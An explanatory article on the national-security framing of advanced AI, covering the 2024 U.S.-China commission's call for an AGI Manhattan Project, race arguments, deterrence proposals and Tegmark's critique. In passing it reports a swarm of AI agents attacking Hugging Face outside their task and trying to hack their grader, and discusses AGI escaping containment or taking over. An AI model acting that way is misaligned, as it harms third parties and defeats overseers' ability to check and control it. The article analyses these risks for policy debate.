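# National-security framing of advanced AI and the charge that it serves power rather than safety

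## The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project and the dispute it exposed

National-security framing of advanced AI presents the technology chiefly as a matter of defence, rivalry between states and threats from adversaries. One of the plainest official examples came on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member body that advises the US Congress, proposed a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is an AI system that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Supporters of such a programme hold that the United States must build AGI before China does. Some critics answer that nobody knows how to control AGI, others that the people who invoke security want power or money, and others that talk of a race leads governments to overlook dangers unrelated to rivals. Both sides often treat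 these objections as one.

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists the proposal first among the ten recommendations, out of 32, that the commissioners considered most important. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". It would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to items in the AI supply chain. DX is the higher of two priority grades for Pentagon orders, and a supplier that cannot fill all its orders on time must fill DX orders before those of its other customers. The recommendation does not specify a sum, a lead agency or a deadline.

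The Commission's proposal only loosely resembles the wartime bomb project. The US Army ran that project in secret, and the government owned the bombs. The Commission outlined a plan to send public money to private companies, some of which were already trying to build AGI for their own reasons, and did not say who would own the result.

The definition of the goal is muddled too. The Commission described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and then added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matches a competent person at everything is AGI in the usual sense, but one that surpasses the best human at every task is closer to superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The difference is important for a government that means to own such a system, because it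 is harder for people to check the work of a system far abler than they are than of one about as able.

### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, a USCC commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the defence-software company Palantir, told Reuters that the reason for haste was that "China is racing towards AGI," in a story carried by ThePrint. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC chapter behind the recommendation, has about twenty-five pages on AI, but the term AGI appears only in the recommendation at the head of the chapter.

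Those pages do document a large national effort. In July 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player of the board game Go, China's State Council issued a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and application by 2030. The Commission cites an estimate that the Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, and a government target to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. For military uses, it relies on a count by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to concern AI directly, and 38 percent of those, the largest group, were for autonomous vehicles. The Commission warns that the count is a dated snapshot.

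A good deal of the chapter points the other way. The commissioners found the United States ahead in advanced chips, in computing power and in AI models. They cite one estimate that Chinese firms were around five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and the view of Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, that Chinese firms trailed their American peers in AI by at least two years. They also thought that censorship was holding the Chinese industry back, since companies had to test whether their models gave "safe" answers to between 20,000 and 70,000 questions. (There are slips that a specialist would have caught, among them a "ChatGPT-3" that OpenAI never released.)

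All of this fits a state that wants to lead in AI as an industry and as a military tool. None of it distinguishes a state pursuing AGI from one pursuing better factories and drones, and Helberg's claim required evidence that could. He may have had other grounds, since the commissioners received classified briefings and put some of what they learned into a classified annex that outsiders cannot check. But the public case for an AGI Manhattan Project was thin, and informed people dispute Helberg's claim. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, for example, told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

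### The missing question of control

Neither the recommendation nor the chapter's pages on AI address how anyone would control AGI once the programme had produced it. Control, in this debate, is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system whatever its goals are, and loss of control means they can no longer do so. Control differs from alignment, which means giving the system goals that match what its makers or humanity intend, so that if alignment worked perfectly, nobody would need to stop the system.

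The chapter does use the word "control", but about other things. One passage deals with the Communist Party's control over what Chinese chatbots may write. Another covers the American wish for China and Russia to commit to having only humans, never AI, control nuclear weapons. The commissioners also note that American and Chinese experts worry that AI advice could push commanders into rash decisions in a crisis. The chapter treats AI safety mainly as a matter of diplomacy. China attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Chinese and American officials met behind closed doors in Geneva in May 2024. The Commission dismissed these contacts as "surface-level engagement".

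One innocent explanation for the gap is that Congress gave the Commission the job of reporting on what trade and economic relations with China mean for national security. People with that job will tend to see a new technology as something that one of two countries gets first. None of the six public hearings the commissioners held that year was about the safety of AI.

The case for racing depends on what the winner would gain. The Commission expected the country that leads in key technologies to "tip the balance of power in its favor". In bolder versions of the race narrative (the claim that the United States and China are racing to advanced AI and that the winner gains lasting dominance), the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals. A government gets neither of these benefits from a system it cannot direct, so a plan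 to win the race needs to explain how the government would control the system, even if winning is its only goal.

### From the 2017 plan to the talks of 2026

The idea of AI as a contest between two powers was several years old when the commissioners took it up. China released its plan in July 2017. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a separate body that Congress had set up to study AI and defence, delivered its final report. *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025), from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, still cites that report in support of regular government comparisons of American and rival technology. In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI was close and that the American state would end up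 running its development. Later that year Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out in *Machines of Loving Grace* an "entente strategy" in which democracies gain a lead in AI and trade its benefits for support. The Commission's report appeared the month after Amodei's essay. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024), one distressed commenter held Aschenbrenner's essay partly responsible because so many important people had read it. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it is a guess.

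A few weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, Axios, in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), found a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China and little intention, in Congress or the new administration, to regulate the AI industry. Washington loosened its chip controls somewhat that year by letting Nvidia export its second most powerful chip to China, according to the Turkish outlet Habertürk in *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD’yi geride bırakıyor!*. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to talk about AI itself, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to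 The Express Tribune in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

### What became of the proposal

The Commission can only advise, and within a year the AGI programme was no longer its top recommendation. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner appointed by the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, was still defending the programme in February 2025, when he told Axios that the United States had to be the first mover. By November the top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, as The Tribune reported in *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Kuiken and another commissioner, Leland Miller, argued for that body on the ChinaTalk podcast, in *The China Commission's Report*.

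In the 2025 report, the commissioners again proposed a crash programme, this time for quantum technology, with a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. Their reasoning, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), mentions AI only in parentheses: whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy. The USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) also leaves AI out of its list of that year's topics, which runs from space to supply chains and electrification. However, one of the ten priority recommendations was classified and touched on AI, so the public list does not show everything the commissioners wanted.

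By the time the Commission returned to AI at length, its concern had changed. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper published in March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in its glossary, but its subject is China's use of open models (models that anyone may download and adapt) in factories. Chinese firms that use such models collect industrial data, the data improve later systems, and the cycle depends less and less on the best chips. The staff concluded that even successful controls on computing power for training might not stop China from gaining an advantage this way. Kuiken, who had been arguing for a race to AGI thirteen months earlier and was now vice chair, told Reuters that China's lead in putting AI into robots and other machines was compounding over time, as Habertürk relayed.

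The 2026 annual report, which the USCC dates to 18 November, covers the "AI tech stack", the layers of chips, software and models that AI systems run on, among other topics. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), relaying CNBC, says the commissioners found that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, that export controls had preserved a significant gap in computing power, and that Chinese companies were evading the controls by renting chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. UDN's *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, counts 30 recommendations, including protecting sensitive data, strengthening chip production and helping Taiwan withstand pressure. Neither account mentions an AGI programme. Because both are short, this is only weak evidence that the commission has dropped the idea, though it fits the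 trend of the previous two years.

### Three claims that the debate runs together

The factual claim is that people cannot control AGI or, more modestly, that nobody yet knows how. The physicist Max Tegmark made this claim in his reply to the Commission. The motive claim is that the speaker invokes national security because he wants power, votes or contracts. The effect claim is that the framing distorts policy regardless of who uses it or why, because officials who think in terms of rivals will look hard for stolen secrets and enemy weapons and may not look for a system that its own makers cannot stop.

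The factual, motive and effect claims can each be true while the other two are false. A company head might tell a Senate committee that America must build AGI before China does, and ask for federal money. If she believes what she says and the senators fund the same safety tests they would have funded anyway, but nobody can control the finished system, only the factual claim is true. If engineers have learned to control such systems, she only wants the contract, and the senators decide as they would have without her, only the motive claim is true. If she is sincere and enough testing would make the system controllable, but the senators cut the testing because it would slow the race, only the effect claim is true.

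Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the others. Helberg's post at Palantir is a fair reason to ask about motive, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could control AGI. Tegmark could be right about control even if no commissioner acted in bad faith. The case for the programme also rests on the premise that China is racing, which could be true even if all three criticisms were.

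The Commission's silence on control is better evidence for the effect claim than for the motive claim. Its twelve members, drawn from both parties, expected the technology to surpass the sharpest human minds, but what they published about acquiring it deals with contracts and supply priorities. Their mandate to watch China can explain that on its own. Still, the silence is evidence about what the commissioners attended to, while the effect claim is about what governments do. The recommendation is a poor test of that claim because the Commission had moved it down its list within a year.

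## The case for treating advanced AI as a national-security matter

The U.S.-China Commission asked Congress for a crash programme but published little reasoning to justify one. Leopold Aschenbrenner had set out that reasoning five months earlier, in June 2024, in *Situational Awareness*, and people who want democracies to lead in AI still argue along much the same lines. They expect AI to do scientific research soon, including on weapons and on AI itself. A country ahead by a year or two, or perhaps by a few months, could then become militarily unbeatable. That country might be China, and a dictatorship with such power might never fall. They conclude that democracies have to stay ahead, and can use part of a comfortable lead to make the technology safe.

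### From faster research to an unbeatable army

According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aschenbrenner expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. This kind of rapid progress, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, is usually called an intelligence explosion.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on geopolitics, Aschenbrenner argues that a country with billions of automated scientists and engineers could make a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, which would normally force an attacker to bring three to five times as many troops. The American-led coalition did not have that many, yet it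 won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open an equally wide gap.

Aschenbrenner also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the country that fell behind. Better sensors could find its quietest submarines and its mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile launched. In a fast intelligence explosion, even a lead of months might be enough, because AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. The more advanced systems might disable an enemy's forces by hacking alone. All of this is conjecture, and he mostly words it that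 way ("it seems likely", "it's plausible"), though he also writes that there would be "no contest".

Aschenbrenner's view of China was more careful than the one Jacob Helberg gave Reuters. He did not claim that China was already racing to AGI. In 2024 he ranked its models with those of second-tier American companies at best, and he expected the Chinese government to mobilise only once it "wakes up to AGI". But he thought China could then catch up by building faster and stealing American technology. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and in ten years China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. In his judgement, American companies guarded their research so badly that Chinese spies could take the key methods or even a finished model. He therefore recommended planning for an all-out Chinese effort. That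 is a reasonable planning assumption, but it is a much weaker claim than saying China is already racing.

### Why it matters who is ahead

Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could refuse an order. Aschenbrenner fears that a robotic army and police force, obedient to one person, would remove that check, while AI systems watched every citizen for signs of disloyalty. No coup or uprising could then succeed, and the regime could last indefinitely. He says he prefers democracies because he does not know which values are right, and free societies leave room to find out and to correct mistakes.

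In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned that China has "hands down the clearest path" to an AI-enabled totalitarian state, as IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*. He reasoned that China is second only to the United States in AI and already uses AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs.

Amodei also worried about how democracies might use AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he would let them use it for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home but accept similar tools against autocracies abroad. He was also uneasy about autonomous weapons, because a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's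 cooperation.

If automation frees a ruler in Beijing from needing willing soldiers, it does the same for a president in Washington. This complicates the case, because an American lead then protects freedom only as long as American law and courts restrain the people who hold it. Aschenbrenner writes of the "terrible temptation" to use such power and puts his hope in the American constitution. One can still prefer the country with a working constitution to the one without, and most of the argument for an American lead rests on that preference.

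### Bargain, prepare or sabotage

These writers agree on the danger but not on policy. Amodei's entente strategy, from *Machines of Loving Grace*, aims to win without a war. Max Tegmark quotes its central passage and attacks it in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Under the strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then combine military superiority (the stick) with an offer to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it (the carrot), much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest and taking the deal. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991",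 a lasting version of the moment when the Cold War ended and democracies had the upper hand.

The plan works only if China's leaders prefer the bargain to a fight as their position worsens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubted that a great power would wait so patiently. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. The three argued that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence loses whatever happens. If the rival succeeds, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control of the system, everyone may die. The threatened state therefore has every reason to wreck the project first, by hacking it, tampering with the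 model's training or, as a last resort, bombing the data centres.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They believe it already exists, since big data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, and they want governments to make it stable. Rival states would tell one another which projects would provoke an attack and build data centres away from cities. They would also keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands while competing in chips and ordinary military uses. By this reasoning, an AGI Manhattan Project like the one the Commission wanted is a mistake even for a government that cares only about American power, because it invites sabotage.

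The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on detection. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a data centre training a far more powerful model can look from outside much like one running a model for customers. A government that cannot tell the two apart may strike too late or strike a harmless project.

At RAND, a nonprofit that has advised the American military since the 1940s, the emphasis was on preparation. Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best one percent of humans. He then listed five problems that AGI could cause:

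- a sudden "wonder weapon", for instance the ability to find so many holes in an enemy's networks that one cyberattack settles the conflict;
- a slower shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI, if it changes whether hiding beats finding, or precision beats numbers;
- a "malicious mentor" that takes people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons;
- an AGI with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor, perhaps after breaking out of the computers meant to contain it;
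- instability from the race itself, which might provoke the conflict that each side hopes to deter.

Mitre wanted officials to understand the technology, let military operators experiment with it, and prepare plans for contingencies, including a surprise Chinese lead and a loss of control. He did not call for a race. His testimony is a small piece of evidence against the strongest version of the effect claim, because he treated AI as a security problem throughout and still included loss of control among the dangers. It does not show whether governments fund work on loss of control as readily as work on wonder weapons.

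### Amodei's plan to slow down without falling behind

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale AI quickly, but by September 2026 he was arguing that AI companies should slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first was that since roughly that summer AI had been advancing drastically faster, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought this process, called recursive self-improvement and the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was unrelated to their assigned task, and the agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months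 an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He did not ask for a halt. People had proposed pausing AI since 2023, and he thought this had made little sense at first, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, but that current models could teach them a great deal. He wrote that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capability levels, and researchers used the time well, they could greatly reduce the risk.

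His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* mentions desks, badges and company laptops. The evaluators check whether the company trains and safeguards its models as it claims to, and they report incidents. Bank supervisors already work this way in some places. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
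2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, including an exemption from antitrust law, since a pact among competitors to slow down may be illegal.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei would start with a ban on AI help for biological weapons. Testing of powerful models before release would come next, and after that a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thought a complete pause unlikely, because checking it would be so hard.

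Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and against Chinese firms renting computing power abroad, and better protection from theft. He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. He argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both governments more room to negotiate limits later.

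Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected any pause in AI development. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress (2026). Amodei cited Bessent with approval on the danger of a Chinese lead, but concluded that some slowdown is still possible and that its size depends on China.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, argues that the plan is weakest on verification. Amodei modeled the speed limit on SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks that capped missiles, which satellites could count. No instrument measures how fast an AI system improves its successor. The column also cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage.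 The columnist thinks Amodei has assumed this scenario, and reports that in the model it ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut. The model has only four parameters, but the result suggests that persuading Beijing of the danger could matter more than the chip controls.

Amodei's essay might make persuasion difficult. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a grave danger. However, the two governments agreed to talks within weeks of the essay, so its language did not prevent a first meeting.

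### How a lead in models would win a war

Amodei claims that if China took the lead, its projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if those risks did not materialize, they would be able "to militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the military claim "more asserted than demonstrated".

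Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, first asks what the lead would be in. One country can have the better model while the other has better robots, more factories or more electricity, and the best model in September may be second-best in October. He then asks how the better model would lead to a military victory. However well it scores on tests, somebody still has to design the drones, find the minerals, make the parts, train the units that fly them and get everything to the battlefield.

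Advocates' own scenarios somewhat support him. In written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, David Feith imagined a crisis over Taiwan in which Chinese hackers use AI to blind American missile defences, attack drones launch from trucks and warehouses beside American bomber bases, and Chinese-made equipment inside data centres destabilises the power grid. AI is one part of this plan, and the other parts depend on years of smuggling and sabotage.

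The best answer to Bauschard begins with cyberattack, which requires almost no manufacturing. A model that finds software flaws can be used the day it is ready, and its owner can run thousands of copies. In a Stanford FSI interview, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, who works on national-security policy at Anthropic, put the American lead at six to nine months and said that with advanced cyber capabilities, that much time "really matters". During those months, the leading country can find holes in its rival's networks that the rival cannot yet find and repair. If it uses them at the start of a war to disable air defences, communications and supply systems, its ordinary forces can fight the rest of the war with the equipment they already have. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face showed that AI agents can already attack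 real targets together, though a company's servers are much easier to attack than a military network.

Bauschard concedes much of this, writing that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. He objects that Amodei never named such a gap, but the cyber route is an example of one.

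Disabling a country's networks would not secure dominance over it, though, because it may still have submarines with nuclear missiles, and an enemy would have to be very confident to gamble that they wouldn't be fired. To argue for dominance, advocates need Aschenbrenner's longer route through new weapons, where a small lead is less likely to be enough. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of six to nine months would be worth five to seven and a half years of ordinary progress. A gap like the one in the Gulf War would take two or three years to open at that pace. For nine months to be enough, research would have to run at about 27 times its normal speed. The coalition in 1991 had also built its weapons and trained with them, while a lead in superintelligence is at first a lead in designs. Aschenbrenner would reply that robots will build the factories too,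 but he allows up to a decade for that to show in the size of the economy.

A Chinese lead of several months could plausibly be dangerous, above all in a crisis, and a government can want to avoid one without believing it would bring Chinese dominance. The stronger claim, that whoever leads can impose its will on everyone, depends on AI far more capable than any that exists. Bauschard asks why the United States would still control an AI that could sweep aside factories, armies and nuclear deterrents.

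### What the advocates claim about control

None of them claims that the problem is solved. Aschenbrenner, who came closest to a clear verdict, called reliable control of AI systems much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem" in a chapter summary that BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness* reproduces. He thought it was solvable, but added that things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion and that failure could easily be catastrophic. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach reviewed the essay's predictions and concluded that later research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems had weakened this optimism.

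In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei more or less took control of AI for granted. He has since described that essay as a picture of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed", so the entente strategy shows what democracies might do with AI that obeys them but gives no reason to think AI will obey them. By late 2026 he had stated a position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that he believes people can build AI safely, that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In his view, control is achievable in time if companies and governments are careful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that he has to assert it because Anthropic's strategy would otherwise make no sense.

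Mitre told the senators that AGI might escape human control and that the government should plan for that possibility. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also treat control as uncertain, and their theory of deterrence relies partly on this uncertainty, because a rival has to fear an AI project whether its makers keep control of it or lose it.

Tegmark wrote that his opponents Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that smarter-than-human machines could take over, and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control". The dispute over whether AGI is controllable is therefore about whether people will learn to control such systems before they build them, which depends partly on how much time they have.

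### How much time a lead can buy

Aschenbrenner thought that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it during the intelligence explosion, for example by stopping for six months to check that its systems were safe. A country two years ahead could do this and keep its lead, but one only two months ahead could not. This is a clever part of the national-security case because it makes the worry about controlling AI a reason to get further ahead.

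The actual lead lies between his two figures. Chhabra's six to nine months fits a Commerce Department analysis, which found DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the leading Chinese models, about eight months behind the best American ones, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. That lead would cover Aschenbrenner's six-month stop with little to spare, but not the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, if companies may slow only by the length of their lead. Chhabra thinks the lead would be nearer 18 months if Chinese developers could not distil American models. Chhabra (2025) also told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. Amodei's slowdown therefore depends on the measures against China in his plan. Those measures would also protect Anthropic's business, which is a reason to have someone else check the estimates, though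 not an argument against the measures.

Some people who take the Chinese threat seriously think that even 18 months is far too short. Eli Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American lead will be that long, so the time has to come from an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate. Research would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Aschenbrenner had called a safety treaty "fanciful", because in a close race either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other could respond.

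## The charge that control is a false hope

Aschenbrenner thought a country could use part of its lead to make AGI safe, and Lifland thinks no American lead will be long enough. Max Tegmark goes further, arguing that racing to AGI uses up the time in which people might learn to control it, so the winner ends up with a system nobody controls and gains no power from it. He made this argument in *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 attack on Amodei's entente strategy. "Hopium", a blend of hope and opium, is his name for the belief that whoever builds AGI will be able to control it. The day after the Commission called for a Manhattan Project, Tegmark (2024) repeated the argument in harsher words in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* and added an accusation of fraud.

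### Why Tegmark expects AGI before control

Tegmark needs to show only that AGI will probably arrive before anyone has worked out how to control or align it, not when it will arrive. He writes that forecasts of the time until AGI had shrunk from decades to years, while controlling it had proved harder than many researchers expected. Just as people found it easier to build flying machines than mechanical birds, he argues, they are finding it easier to build thinking machines than to understand brains.

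Researchers have traditionally hoped either to control such a system, perhaps by proving mathematically what it can and cannot do, or to align it so that it stays aligned as it makes itself far more intelligent. Tegmark thinks much of what companies call alignment is the smaller job of training language models not to produce slurs or instructions for weapons. This training changes what a model says but not necessarily its goals, much as a committed Nazi might learn to keep his opinions to himself. Tegmark also expects the first AGI to be a language model connected to memory, databases and other programs, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids too primitive to count as a coherent field.

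Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He says that a company claiming to have a plan but to be hiding it from competitors would be lying. If the company lost the race, he argues, it would be better off with a competitor's AGI under control than with machines in charge, so it has every reason to share. But a company that expects to win, or wants to sell its safety methods, could keep a real plan secret without lying about it.

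One of the readers who took up the challenge in the comments proposed collecting large sets of artificial examples of human values and training the model on them before it becomes capable enough to fool its trainers. Tegmark answered that the plan contained no theorems, proofs or numerical limits on risk. The commenter thought such proofs were out of reach and preferred several imperfect safeguards, each catching some of what the others miss, citing a bet between two researchers, due for settlement in 2027, over whether formal proof can be used to design three locks that nobody can open illegitimately. If researchers still disagree about what proof can do for locks, a proof that covers everything an AGI might do is a long way off. That makes Tegmark's standard look impractical, but it also supports his pessimism about control.

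Tegmark expects a race to make matters worse. If democracies scale up quickly, he expects China to do the same and both sides to cut corners on safety. He also expects AGI to set off an intelligence explosion. On his account, competition would push each government to hand more decisions to its AI, including decisions about defence, and the winner would end up with its armed forces and banks connected to a system it could not stop.

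### Arms race or suicide race

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes. Whether an AGI race would be an arms race or a suicide race depends on how likely people are to keep control of the AGI.

Suppose the United States and China can each race or hold back. A country that wins the race with its AGI under control gets 100 points. If its rival wins with AGI under control, it loses 50. If anyone loses control, both countries lose 1,000. If both hold back, both get zero. When both race, each wins half the time. Call the chance that the winner keeps control *q*. For either country, the average result of a mutual race is then

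*q* × (½ × 100 − ½ × 50) − (1 − *q*) × 1,000 = 1,025*q* − 1,000.

This is better than zero only if *q* is above 1,000/1,025, or about 0.976. Two countries that trusted each other should therefore race only if the risk of losing control were below about one in 41. Tegmark thinks the risk is far higher.

The calculation changes without trust. Suppose China will race whatever the United States does. Let *q₀* be the chance of control if China races alone, and *q₁* the chance if both race. If the United States holds back, its expected payoff is −50*q₀* − 1,000(1 − *q₀*) = 950*q₀* − 1,000. If it races, its expected payoff is 1,025*q₁* − 1,000. Racing is therefore better unless the extra competition lowers *q₁* to less than about 0.927*q₀* (950/1,025 of *q₀*).

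That remains true however low the chance of control is. If the chance is 50 percent when China races alone, the United States should still race as long as doing so lowers it by less than about four percentage points. Someone could accept everything Tegmark says about how hard control is and still want to race, because she thinks China will not stop and a second competitor will make little difference to safety.

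Taking *q₀* as 0.90 and *q₁* as 0.85, the results for the United States are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0 | −145 |
| **United States races** | −10 | −129 |

Here each country should do whatever it expects the other to do. If both chances rise by five points, to *q₀* = 0.95 and *q₁* = 0.90, a country gains 45 by racing alone. If China races, the United States loses 78 by racing too and 98 by staying out. Each country therefore races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced, which would leave them at zero. If instead *q₀* stays at 0.90 and *q₁* falls to 0.80, the United States loses 180 by joining the race and 145 by staying out, so it should hold back whatever China does. In the other two cases, it should race if China does.

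The values of victory, defeat and disaster are the same in all three cases. A change of a few percentage points in the chance of control turns one case into another, and nobody can estimate that chance that precisely. Much of the disagreement between Tegmark and the people he criticises is therefore about whether China would hold back if the United States did, and how much a second racer harms safety.

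### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Gideon Futerman of Oxford come close to Tegmark's conclusion without saying how likely loss of control is. They accept two premises of the case for racing: superintelligence would give the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and act to survive. They argue that anyone who holds these premises should fear a race.

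Critics begin with how bad a loss of control would be. A system that can overpower China's armed forces can also overpower America's, so the more its builders expect from it, the more they stand to lose if it stops obeying.

The premises also make losing control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states would keep up, or would see what was coming and interfere. One state could pull decisively ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast around the level of superintelligence, probably because AI systems had taken over AI research. Engineers would then have very little time to replace control methods that worked on weaker systems, and competitive pressure would leave them fewer people and computers for the job.

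Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning against the idea that a lead gives a country time for safety work. They argue that a lead long enough for careful safety work is also long enough to provoke an attack, because a rival that understands the stakes and sees itself losing has a reason to attack the project. The rival might hold back if it did not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. It might hold back if it did not know about the project, but a project that large is hard to hide. It might also hold back if it still expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare.

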